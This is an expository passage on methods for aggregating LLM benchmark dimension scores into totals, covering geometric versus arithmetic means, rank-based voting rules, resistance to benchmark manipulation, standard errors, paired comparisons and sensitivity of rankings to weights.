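A dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how much the rule can matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10% and adds up the scores. The framework is a list of tasks that people can assess by hand, not a fixed automatic test. By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the figures are only an example.

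GPT-5 scored 100% in reading and writing and in mathematics, 90% in general knowledge, 70% in reasoning, 60% in auditory processing, 40% in visual processing and in memory retrieval, 30% in speed, and 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave two figures for working memory. Its summary table listed 50%, which gave a total of 58%, but its detailed table added up to 40%, which the current version uses. The calculations below use 58% because the critique they test uses that total.

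Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their sum can mislead. A system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, blames the equal weights for the same problem. Changing the weights would help only a little, though. Even if memory storage had a weight of 30%, a system without any could still reach 70%.

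Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to compensation itself and proposes averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

total = ½ × (area under the curve of M_p between p = −1 and p = 1)

GPT-5's score then falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Using the geometric mean alone, Fourati gives GPT-5 a score of 16% and GPT-4 a score of 0%.

The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati treats the zero. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a floor of 0.000001. The other nine scores, as fractions, multiply to 0.00907. Multiplying this by the floor and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. A floor of 0.01 would give 39%. The table gives both measures for four floors.

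| Score used for memory storage | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 29% |
| 0.0001% (Fourati's floor) | 16% | 24% |
| 0% | 0% | 22% |

The published scores are too coarse to determine which floor is right. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole percentage points of the total, so the smallest step within a domain is 10%, and they describe current models' memory storage as "near 0%". The difference between a floor of one in a million and a floor of 1% is far smaller than anything they measured, yet it changes the geometric mean by 23 points.

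The floor also affects how much an improvement raises the total score. To show that fixing one weakness can bring a disproportionate gain, Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise identical. The geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. But 23 of those 39 points come from raising the memory storage score from the floor of one in a million to 1%, and only 16 from raising it the rest of the way to 30%.

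Averaging over many exponents makes the result less sensitive to the floor, since no floor can push Fourati's measure for GPT-5 below 22%. But the range of exponents is still a choice, which Fourati defends partly by comparing the results with difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on one of these, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test is little guide to what the percentage on another should be, and easier puzzles would have brought GPT-5 closer to 58%.

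Geometric means also depend on how finely the evaluator divides an ability. When Fourati applies them within the domains too, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19% because the model gets zero on adaptation, a subtest worth a tenth of that domain. A model is more likely to get zero on at least one subtest when there are more of them.

Scores above zero can cause similar trouble. Fourati also lists the results of four models on 17 automatically graded benchmarks. Recalculating two of the totals gives:

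| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of 17 benchmarks | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Geometric mean of 17 benchmarks | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Screen understanding (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 3.5 | 36.2 |
| Contest mathematics (MathArena Apex) | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Claude has the higher geometric mean mainly because GPT-5.1 did very badly on screen understanding, which is the kind of weakness a geometric mean should expose. But Claude's 0.6-point lead in contest mathematics affects the result as much as a lead of 80 to 50 on another benchmark would, because the ratio is the same. When scores are this close to zero, one extra solution can produce such a ratio.

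Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean doesn't fit this definition of AGI, since an AI that matches an educated adult must do so in every domain. A geometric mean doesn't seem like a good replacement when a domain score is zero. The definition suggests a pass mark of 100% in each of the ten domains. GPT-5 reached 100% in two of them.

### Tasks that need two abilities at once

The main practical argument against compensation is that real tasks often need several abilities together. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, tested this with a benchmark called CrossEval. It has 100 questions for each of seven abilities, such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and 100 for each of seven pairs, such as coding with reasoning. Human experts graded three sample answers to every question from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then graded 17 models, most of them from 2024, using these graded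 answers as a guide. In a trial on the sample answers, its grades correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'.

Zhong and colleagues found 58 cases in which a model's scores for the two separate abilities differed by more than 3 points out of 100. In 38 of them, the score on the joint questions was lower than both separate scores, and in the other 20 it was between them but closer to the lower one.

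The evidence is narrower than it looks from these numbers. In 25 of the 58 cases, the two abilities are Spanish and either reasoning or image recognition. Zhong and colleagues made the joint questions for these cases by translating the English reasoning and image questions into Spanish. Spanish was the model's stronger ability in all 25 cases, so they were comparing its scores on the same questions in English and in Spanish. A model with good Spanish should get similar scores in both languages anyway.

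The other 33 cases use questions written for the pair. All six that involve tool use fit the weakest-link idea well. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 47.9 in tool use, 69.2 in coding and 52.2 on questions that needed both. The joint score is closer to the minimum than to the arithmetic mean (58.5), the geometric mean (57.6) or the harmonic mean (56.6). In all 11 cases that combine coding with long documents, the joint score is below both separate scores. This could be because a model has two chances to fail or because the joint questions were harder. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep difficulty constant but had no direct way to check whether they had.

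An experiment with two models avoids this problem by keeping the questions the same. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o write instructions meant to improve one ability at a time, refining them over 100 rounds. Instructions about images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image recognition, its weaker ability, by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning by 1.4, and its joint score rose by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning by 2.9 and lowered its image recognition by 1.0, and its joint score fell by 3.5. Across both models, one ability rose while the other fell in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in nine of those the joint score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. In the tenth, a large exception, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 6.2 points in image recognition, its weaker ability, but its joint score didn't improve. Chance could account for some of these changes, since they are small and each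 set had only 100 questions.

CrossEval therefore moderately supports the claim that a weak ability lowers performance on tasks that depend on it. This doesn't imply that a total over separate questions should penalize unevenness. Suppose the scores of the even and uneven models are the percentages of tasks they complete. If half of a user's tasks need only reasoning and half need only writing, each model completes 60% of them, which is the arithmetic mean of its scores. If every task needs both, and success in one is independent of success in the other, the even model completes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the uneven one 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.

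The geometric mean would rank the models correctly in the second case, because it is the square root of that product. But its values of 60 and 52 are far above the real success rates of 36% and 27%, and the harmonic mean and the minimum are also too high. No formula can calculate the joint success rate from separate scores unless we know how often the two abilities fail together. An evaluator who cares about tasks that need both abilities should write questions that need both and report the scores on them as a separate dimension.

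### What each rule requires of the scale

A rule also has to suit the kind of numbers it combines. Environmental indices, for example, combine quantities as different as noise and air pollution. In 2004, the economists Ebert and Welsch worked out the conditions under which an arbitrary choice of units cannot change the ranking such an index produces.

The arithmetic mean needs common units, because doubling every model's score in one dimension makes that dimension count twice as much. The conversion to a scale from 0 to 100 addresses this, although somebody still has to judge that a point in reasoning is comparable to a point in writing. The arithmetic mean doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to every model's writing score raises every total by the same amount.

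With the geometric mean, by contrast, doubling every model's writing score doesn't change the order of the models, because it multiplies every total by the same factor (√2 if there are two dimensions). But adding a constant to every writing score can change the order. In the example below, graders use a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Reasoning | Writing | Geometric mean of the stars | Geometric mean after conversion to 0–100 |
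|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 5 | 3.16 | 50.0 |
| Second model | 3 | 3.2 | 3.10 | 52.4 |

The order reverses because the conversion subtracts one star before stretching the scale. The geometric mean is meaningful only if a score of zero means none of the quality and 40 means twice as much of it as 20.

Human grades rarely meet this condition. One star for accuracy may mean that nothing in the answer is right, but one star for fluency doesn't mean that the answer contains no language. Difficulty matters too, because a model that gets 0% on hard questions might get 50% on easier ones. The table below shows which changes to one dimension's scale can alter the models' ranking when applied to all models alike.

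| Rule | Can adding a constant change the order? | Can multiplying by a constant change the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Yes | No |
| Harmonic mean | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Pass marks, if the mark moves with the scale | No | No |
| Ranks | No | No |

Using the lowest dimension score as the total assumes that 50 in reasoning is as bad as 50 in writing, which is false if the reasoning questions are harder. The total might then measure little more than performance on the hardest dimension. Pass marks assume much less, because each one only has to make sense within its own dimension.

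### Ranks and win rates

Using ranks avoids the problem of units. The evaluator ranks the models within each dimension and then combines the rankings, much as an election combines voters' preferences. Social choice theory studies rules for combining rankings in this way.

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats in a dimension and adds up the points across dimensions. The mean win rate divides the number of models beaten by the number of opponents and averages over dimensions. Without ties, the two produce the same ranking.

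*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the advantage with three invented systems and six tasks on which lower scores are better. Ranks are in brackets.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.3 (3) | 0.1 (2) | 0.0 (1) |
| Task 2 | 5 (3) | 4 (2) | 3 (1) |
| Task 3 | 10 (1) | 13 (2) | 15 (3) |
| Task 4 | 0.02 (2) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (3) |
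| Task 5 | 1.0 (1) | 2.2 (3) | 2.0 (2) |
| Task 6 | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (2) | 0.2 (1) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 |
| Sum of ranks | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Summing the scores puts A first, mostly because task 3 has the largest numbers. Summing the ranks puts C first, and C would stay first if all the task 3 scores were multiplied by the same positive number.

Colombo and colleagues regard the Borda count as an approximation to the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the separate rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. Finding the Kemeny consensus exactly can take too long when there are many systems. On GLUE, an older language benchmark with 105 systems, the rankings by Borda count and mean score were very similar (rank correlation 0.92). They differed more on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, where the third-best system by mean score was sixth by Borda count.

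Ranks discard the size of the gaps between models. A model that leads its only rival by 0.1 points in two dimensions and trails by 40 in a third would win on ranks. In LLMEval-1, ranks would give harmlessness, on which the models hardly differ, as much influence as accuracy. When scores share a sound common unit, as human grades on one rubric usually do, discarding the gaps seems a serious loss.

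Using ranks does not end compensation either. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) ask whether high performance in one task should make up for low performance in another, and offer eight voting rules as alternatives to the mean. Under one of these, the Borda count, a first place still makes up for a last place. Their threshold rule limits compensation the most. It ranks systems by how few last places they have and uses the places above last only to break ties, but it also counts a narrow last place as equal to a complete failure.

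The other disadvantage of ranks, which min-max scaling shares, is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. A and B from the worked example each win one dimension, so both have a win rate of 50%. The table shows what happens when the evaluator adds one more model.

| Models in the test | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A (70, 50) and B (45, 87.5) | 50% | 50% |
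| With a third model that scores 60 and 40 | 75% | 50% |
| With a third model that scores 30 and 60 | 50% | 75% |

The model with scores of 60 and 40 is worse than A in both dimensions, but B beats it only in writing. A developer could therefore improve A's position by entering a weaker version of A.

Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. They repeated this 50 times. On GLUE, with 30 systems, the order changed an average of 8.0 times under the Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which compares how many systems a given system beats on most tasks with how many beat it. The order never changed under the arithmetic or geometric mean, because each system's mean depends only on its own scores.

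Comparing models only in pairs avoids this, but the results may not produce a consistent ranking. In an example from Colombo and colleagues, C beats B on four of six tasks and B beats A on four of six, but A and C each beat the other on three.

Stanford University's HELM project, a large set of language model benchmarks, has used both mean win rates and mean scores. HELM covers measures as different as accuracy, toxicity and efficiency, as Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) describe in *HELM Lite*. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, the project first adopted the mean win rate because averaging such different scales would have been problematic. In 2025 a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a lot when a score varies slightly. The switch makes sense if the newer tests share a common scale,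 because the main reason for using win rates would then no longer apply. HELM has received only maintenance since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### How easily a developer could manipulate each rule

Ranks may also be harder to cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tasks as voters and training on a task's test questions as a bribe. For each model, it calculates the fewest tasks the developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training raises the score on a task to 100% and leaves the other scores unchanged.

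Under the arithmetic mean, the developer picks the tasks with the most room for improvement until

sum of the gains ≥ number of tasks × gap to the leader

If a model's average score across 24 tasks trails by 5 points, it needs 120 more points in total to catch up, which it can get by raising three tasks from 60% to 100%. Under the mean win rate, a score of 100% on a task counts no more than a score just above the best competitor's, so the developer has to win many tasks rather than a few by a wide margin.

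The table shows the median number of tasks over all models, for two automatically graded tests.

| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks against every rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

These medians describe typical models, many of which are far from first place. Cheating matters more among models already close to the top, where the advantage of win rates is less clear. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on at most five subjects, compared with one (5%) under either the mean win rate or the majority rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are 0.98% for the arithmetic mean, 0.49% for the mean win rate and 0.33% for the majority rule.

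The analysis also keeps the set of competing models fixed, so it doesn't cover the trick of entering a weaker version of one's own model. Doing so can raise the original model's win rate but not its mean score.

The study doesn't cover geometric means, but they look easier to manipulate than arithmetic means when a model has a very low score. If GPT-5.1's developer had trained it to score 100% instead of 1% in contest mathematics, its arithmetic mean over Fourati's 17 benchmarks would have risen by 6 points and its geometric mean by 12.

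Human grading of open-ended answers makes this kind of cheating harder, because there is often no single correct answer for a model to memorise. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly protects the total score under any rule for combining dimension scores, so resistance to cheating is a weak reason to give up the arithmetic mean.

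## Precision, sensitivity and reporting of the scores

A total score depends on a limited number of questions and graders. Other questions would have produced somewhat different scores, and other weights might have changed the models' ranking. An evaluator can estimate the size of both effects, and without these estimates a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is meaningful.

### The standard error of a dimension score

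Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool, and the standard error of the published score is

SE_d = s_d / √n_d

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the model's question scores in dimension d, and n_d is the number of questions. The formula holds because the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n_d question scores has a variance of n_d × s_d². Dividing the sum by n_d divides its variance by n_d², which leaves s_d² / n_d. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

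Suppose a model's question scores have a standard deviation of 30 points in each of three dimensions, which have 10, 40 and 150 questions. The standard errors of the dimension scores are then 9.5, 4.7 and 2.4 points, and halving any of them would take four times as many questions. In about 95% of tests, the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the published one, which is 4.8 points either way for the largest dimension. With only ten questions, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier rises to 2.26 and the range to 21 points either way.

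Adding graders improves precision less than adding questions. Suppose the quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, and each grader's mark adds random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 questions and one grader per answer, the standard error is 3.2. A second grader for every answer lowers it to 2.9, while using the same 200 grades on 200 questions lowers it to 2.3. Miller makes a similar point about letting a model answer each question several times. In an example where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

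The calculation should start from question scores, not from single grades. LLMEval-1 planned three accuracy grades for each of a model's 453 answers. Treating these as 1,359 independent observations would make the standard error too small, by a factor of up to √3. Groups of related questions cause the same problem. Miller corrects for it by adding a term for every pair of different questions i and j in the same group:

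SE² (corrected) = SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ (x_i − mean)(x_j − mean)

On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, it tripled the standard error.

### The standard error of a total

If the dimensions have different questions and graders, their errors are independent, and the same rule about variances gives

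SE_T = √(Σ w_d² × SE_d²)

For the three dimensions above, equal weights give the total a standard error of √(90 + 22.5 + 6) / 3 = 3.6 points, and the ten-question dimension accounts for 76% of the error variance. The pooled average, which weights the dimensions at 5%, 20% and 75%, has a standard error of 2.1 points.

This isn't a good reason to switch to the pooled average, which measures something different. An evaluator who wants equal weights can spread the same 200 questions evenly over the dimensions, which lowers the error of the equally weighted total to 2.1 as well.

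Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found a related effect in HELM results from 37 models. HELM grouped 40 datasets into 16 scenarios before averaging. When Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew random selections of these, two models at the top changed places 22% of the time with the groups and 14% of the time when each dataset counted separately. They recommend leaving the groups out of the total but still publishing the group scores. That makes sense if the groups are mostly historical, as some of HELM's were, but less so if each group stands for an ability that deserves a fixed weight.

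Their study also shows that a standard error calculated from questions covers only the uncertainty due to the choice of questions, not the choice of datasets. Using a tenth of the questions hardly changed HELM's ranking, but using different datasets could easily have changed it.

The formula for SE_T also fails when the dimensions are criteria that people grade on the same answers, because an unusually hard question lowers several criterion scores at once. If five criteria each have a standard error of 1.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.67 if the errors are independent, but 1.31 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7. The evaluator can avoid estimating these correlations by calculating a weighted total for each question and applying s / √n to those totals.

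### What shared graders change

More questions do not reduce an error that comes from the graders themselves. If G graders each mark an equal share of the questions, and their severity has a standard deviation of σ_g, the standard error becomes

√(s_d² / n_d + σ_g² / G)

With three graders and σ_g = 6, the second term is 12. This raises the standard error of the dimension with 150 questions from 2.4 to 4.2, and adding more questions could not reduce it below 3.5.

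The error of the equally weighted total also depends on who marks which dimension. If the same three people mark all three dimensions, a strict group lowers every score, and the error rises from 3.6 to 5.0. With a separate group of three for each dimension, some of the differences in strictness cancel and the error is 4.1.

For comparisons between models, it is better to have the same people grade both models' answers, because their severity then cancels out. Sharing graders makes each model's absolute score less certain but the difference between the models' scores more certain, and most readers care about the difference.

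### Comparing models on the same questions

Shared questions help for the same reason as shared graders, because a hard question tends to lower both models' scores. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

SE_(A−B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same questions. If both totals have a standard error of 2.1 and the models answered different questions, the error of the difference is 3.0, and a lead of 5 points could be chance. If they answered the same questions and ρ is 0.5, the error is 2.1, and the same lead is more than twice as large as its error. Miller puts the reduction in variance for ρ = 0.5 at a third, but the formula gives a half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, since it costs nothing.

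With many models, some pairs will seem to differ by chance alone. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. Testing every pair at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

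Mandujano Reyes then compared six small models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, but only three still did after the correction. Only two of those three differences were also significant under another reasonable statistical model. Ranking LLMEval-1's 12 models involves 66 pairs, so with this correction a lead would have to be about 3.4 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant.

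Xunfei-xinghuo leads Baichuan-7B-Align in LLMEval-1 by only 0.006 stars over 453 questions. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, this lead would count as more than chance only if the difference between their question scores had a standard deviation below 0.067 stars. A change of one star by one of the three graders on one of the five criteria moves a question score by that much. The two models would therefore have to receive almost identical grades on nearly every question, which is very unlikely, so third and fourth place are effectively a tie.

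### When a dimension score tells more than the total

The score for a small dimension may have so large an error that the total score gives a better estimate of that dimension. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test for this, which educational testers use to decide whether to report subscores. It compares how well the dimension's own score and the total score predict a test-taker's true dimension score.

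The dimension's own score predicts it as well as its reliability allows:

reliability = V_d / (V_d + SE_d²)

where V_d is the variance of the true dimension scores across models. The total predicts it with an accuracy of

(correlation between true dimension score and true total)² × (reliability of the total)

A dimension score adds information only if it predicts a model's true score on that dimension better than the total score does. The total can be the better predictor because it rests on many more questions, and models that are good at one thing are usually good at others.

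Suppose that in each of the same three dimensions, true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and that they correlate at 0.9 between dimensions. All the models answer the same questions, and with ρ = 0.5, half of each error variance comes from differences in question difficulty that affect every model equally. The test should exclude this half.

| Questions in the dimension | Accuracy of its own score | Accuracy of the equally weighted total |
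|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

A model's total score is a better guide to its ability in the smallest dimension than its score on that dimension's ten questions. The ten-question score would be worth reporting separately only if the correlation between dimensions were below about 0.6. A weighted combination of the two scores predicts that ability at least as well as either score alone, but it also pulls every model's profile towards the average.

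Haberman's test describes typical models, so it can miss a model that is good at everything except safety. An evaluator may therefore have reason to report a dimension that fails the test, as long as the standard error appears next to the score.

### Are the dimensions distinct abilities?

The test depends on how strongly true abilities correlate, and the evidence for language models is mixed. In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 automatically graded reasoning tasks. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Scores on two tasks about recalling attributes from lists were almost interchangeable, while scores for judging sentences about sports correlated only weakly with scores for solving puzzles about liars.

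Kearns used factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size and fitted a second version that included size. In that version, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps.

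The thesis's comparisons don't fully support Kearns's conclusion that the single general ability was an illusion created by model size. The second version also converted the scores to log-odds after correcting for guessing, and a version with this conversion but without model size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The conversion therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. The third factor also involves tasks that few models except the largest can do, so it may partly reflect the difficulty of those tasks instead of a separate ability.

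In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Stanford researchers Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 of the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They found a single general ability and argue that the eight subject scores add little to the total.

Their main statistic, omega, is 0.998, which they interpret as the share of common variance due to one general factor. But they calculated it from a statistical model with only one factor, so it could not have revealed a second. Omega is also close to 1 for almost any long test. With 428 questions, the formula gives 0.98 even if each question has a correlation of only 0.3 with the general factor.

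The better evidence is that subject labels explained just 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. After removing the general factor, questions from the same subject were no more alike than questions from different subjects. The models' estimated abilities in the four largest subjects correlated with their overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. Sharma and colleagues call this near-redundancy, but the correlation of 0.81, for mathematics, leaves a third of the variation in that subject unexplained. With 29 models and an average accuracy of 17%, it is hard to tell whether that third is due to chance or to real differences between models.

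Finer divisions need many more questions. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models from three benchmarks. Abilities with fewer than ten questions gave unstable results. All three benchmarks had more than ten questions for 19 abilities, and for 14 of these the estimates from any two benchmarks correlated at more than 0.5. The estimates are therefore fairly repeatable, but the 14 abilities may not be distinct, because one general mathematical ability would also make the benchmarks agree.

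It seems safe to assume that language models have a strong general ability plus some narrower ones, and that a typical set of subject scores contains less separate information than the number of scores suggests. Criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness may differ more from each other than two school subjects do, but neither Kearns nor the Stanford researchers tested this.

### Finding the weight at which two models change places

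Chance is only one reason to doubt a ranking. To test it against other weights, an evaluator can raise the weight of one dimension and let the others share the rest equally. Suppose one model leads by a points on the average of the other dimensions, and its rival leads by b points in the dimension in question. They tie when (1 − w) × a = w × b, so the crossing weight is

w = a / (a + b)

In LLMEval-1, GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by an average of 0.0588 stars on four criteria and trails by 0.017 on harmlessness. The crossing weight, the weight on harmlessness at which the two models would tie, is 0.0588 / (0.0588 + 0.017) = 78%. The actual weight is 20%. Few people would give harmlessness as much as 78%, so GPT-4's first place doesn't depend on the choice of weight. The table applies the formula to each criterion for Xunfei and Baichuan.

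| Criterion | Xunfei's lead, in stars | Weight at which Baichuan moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.010 | Above 50.6% |
| Informativeness | 0.070 | Below 12.2% |
| Fluency | 0.025 | None |
| Coherence | 0.006 | None |
| Harmlessness | −0.060 | Above 27.5% |

Raising the weight on harmlessness by only 7.5 percentage points, or lowering the weight on informativeness by 7.8, would put Baichuan third. Zhang and colleagues found that Baichuan came third and Xunfei fifth when people compared the same answers in pairs and judged them overall. GPT-4's star ratings of those answers also put Baichuan ahead of Xunfei.

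Changing one weight at a time misses combinations, such as more weight on both accuracy and harmlessness. If all possible sets of positive weights are equally likely, the share in which one model leads another is

Σ over the criteria it leads (Π over all other criteria j of g_i / (g_i − g_j))

where g_i is its lead on criterion i and no two leads are equal. Xunfei beats Baichuan under 65% of all possible weights, and GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 under 99.7%. These shares include absurd weights, so they are better for comparing pairs of models than as probabilities.

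### Pairs that no weights can reverse

GPT-4 scores higher than Xunfei on all five criteria, and therefore leads under any positive weights. The gap between their totals is

T_A − T_B = Σ w_d × (S_Ad − S_Bd)

and a sum of positive terms is positive. This relationship, called dominance, also survives any change of scale that keeps the order within each dimension, as well as other rules of combination in which a higher dimension score always raises the total.

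In 52 of the 66 model pairs in LLMEval-1, one model is ahead on every criterion, so the weights don't affect which of the two ranks higher. Of the other 14 pairs, four involve Baichuan, which has the best harmlessness score, and six are among the bottom four models, which are close together. An evaluator could report this count in one sentence to answer most objections to the weights.

Both totals must use the same weights, which a pooled average doesn't guarantee when some answers are ungraded. Dominance in the published scores may also be partly luck. ChatGLM-6B leads NewBing on all five criteria, but by only 0.005 stars on coherence, so a slightly different set of questions could have ended its dominance.

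### How far weights and rules move ranks

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, compared 17 ways of building a total. They invented ten countries with scores on five indicators (two environmental and three social) and ranked them by each method. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | What it changes | Rank correlation with the equally weighted mean | Countries that change rank |
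|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Rule | 0.97 | 5 |
| Counting wins between pairs of countries | Rule | 0.95 | 5 |
| Weights of 15% to 30% | Weights | 0.92 | 5 |
| Minimum | Rule | 0.88 | 10 |
| Weights that favour each country most | Weights, from the data | 0.56 | 10 |
| Principal component analysis | Weights, from the data | 0.55 | 8 |

Moderate changes to the weights mattered about as much as changes to the rule. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against interpreting differences in correlation below about 0.1, so the order of the first four rows means little. Weights calculated from the data had a much larger effect. The country with the worst scores on both environmental indicators came first under principal component analysis because the method gave those indicators negative weights. When each country received the weights that suited it best, another country, with the worst scores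 on all three social indicators, tied for first.

The ranks of countries with even profiles hardly changed, while those of the two countries given extreme profiles changed a lot. The same pattern probably holds for language models, though ten invented countries can't show how large the effect would be in real evaluations. LLMEval-1 should be less sensitive than the invented data because its criteria rise and fall together.

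da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend publishing the range of ranks that each country gets under all defensible methods. If the ranges are narrow, they consider the simplest rule adequate. If they are wide, the separate indicators should stay visible next to the total. This is sensible advice for model rankings too, although "defensible" leaves room for judgment. Under any positive weights at all, GPT-4 could come anywhere from first to third in LLMEval-1, but Baichuan would take first place only with more than 95% of the weight on harmlessness and the rest shared equally.

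### Total, profile or both

Publishing only a total score makes models easy to rank, but readers can't see where a model is weak or test the total against other weights. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* publishes only the dimension scores, so readers who want a total have to choose their own weights.

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the total score optional. Assessors mark seven domains of medical reasoning, such as factual accuracy and handling of uncertainty, from 1 to 5. The main results are the profile of domain scores and a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which no total can offset. Researchers who want a weighted total should fix the weights before they see any results and publish the unweighted domain scores as well.

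The rubric also has separate rules for two kinds of missing score. If a domain doesn't apply to a case, the assessor removes its weight and divides the remaining weights by their sum. For example, if a domain with a weight of 20% doesn't apply, a weight of 30% becomes 30 / 80 = 37.5%. If a domain does apply but the assessor can't judge it, Jiang and colleagues withhold the total so that an unclear answer isn't treated as an irrelevant question. They have not yet tested whether assessors agree when they use the rubric.

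LLMEval's current leaderboard gives automatically graded absolute and relative totals next to scores for academic disciplines, and it states the scale of each. But readers can't reconstruct the totals, because the table shows only six of the 13 disciplines. Qwen3-235B is sixth by total score but would be second by the average of the six disciplines shown. The leaderboard doesn't give standard errors. If each model's 1,000 questions were divided evenly among the disciplines, each discipline would have about 77. With a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the standard error of a discipline score would be 2.3 points, or 0.23 on the table's 10-point scale. The models ranked second to sixth overall have law scores between 9.23 and 9.50, so their order in law means very little.

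For most evaluations it is best to publish both the total score and the profile of dimension scores, with their standard errors. The total alone is acceptable only when one model dominates the others. Developers who want to find weaknesses and don't need to choose a winner can use the profile alone.

### What a reader needs to recompute a total

To check a total, a reader needs the dimension scores, their weights, the rule for combining them and the number of questions. The reader also needs to know which marks count as 0 and 100 on the scale and how missing answers are treated. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and giving each score with its standard error in brackets. For comparisons between models, Miller recommends reporting the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between the models' question scores. An invented example for the three dimensions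 above, with ρ = 0.5, shows that this takes little space.

| | Questions | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 10 | 72 (9.5) | 60 (9.5) | 12 (9.5) |
| Dimension 2 | 40 | 65 (4.7) | 68 (4.7) | −3 (4.7) |
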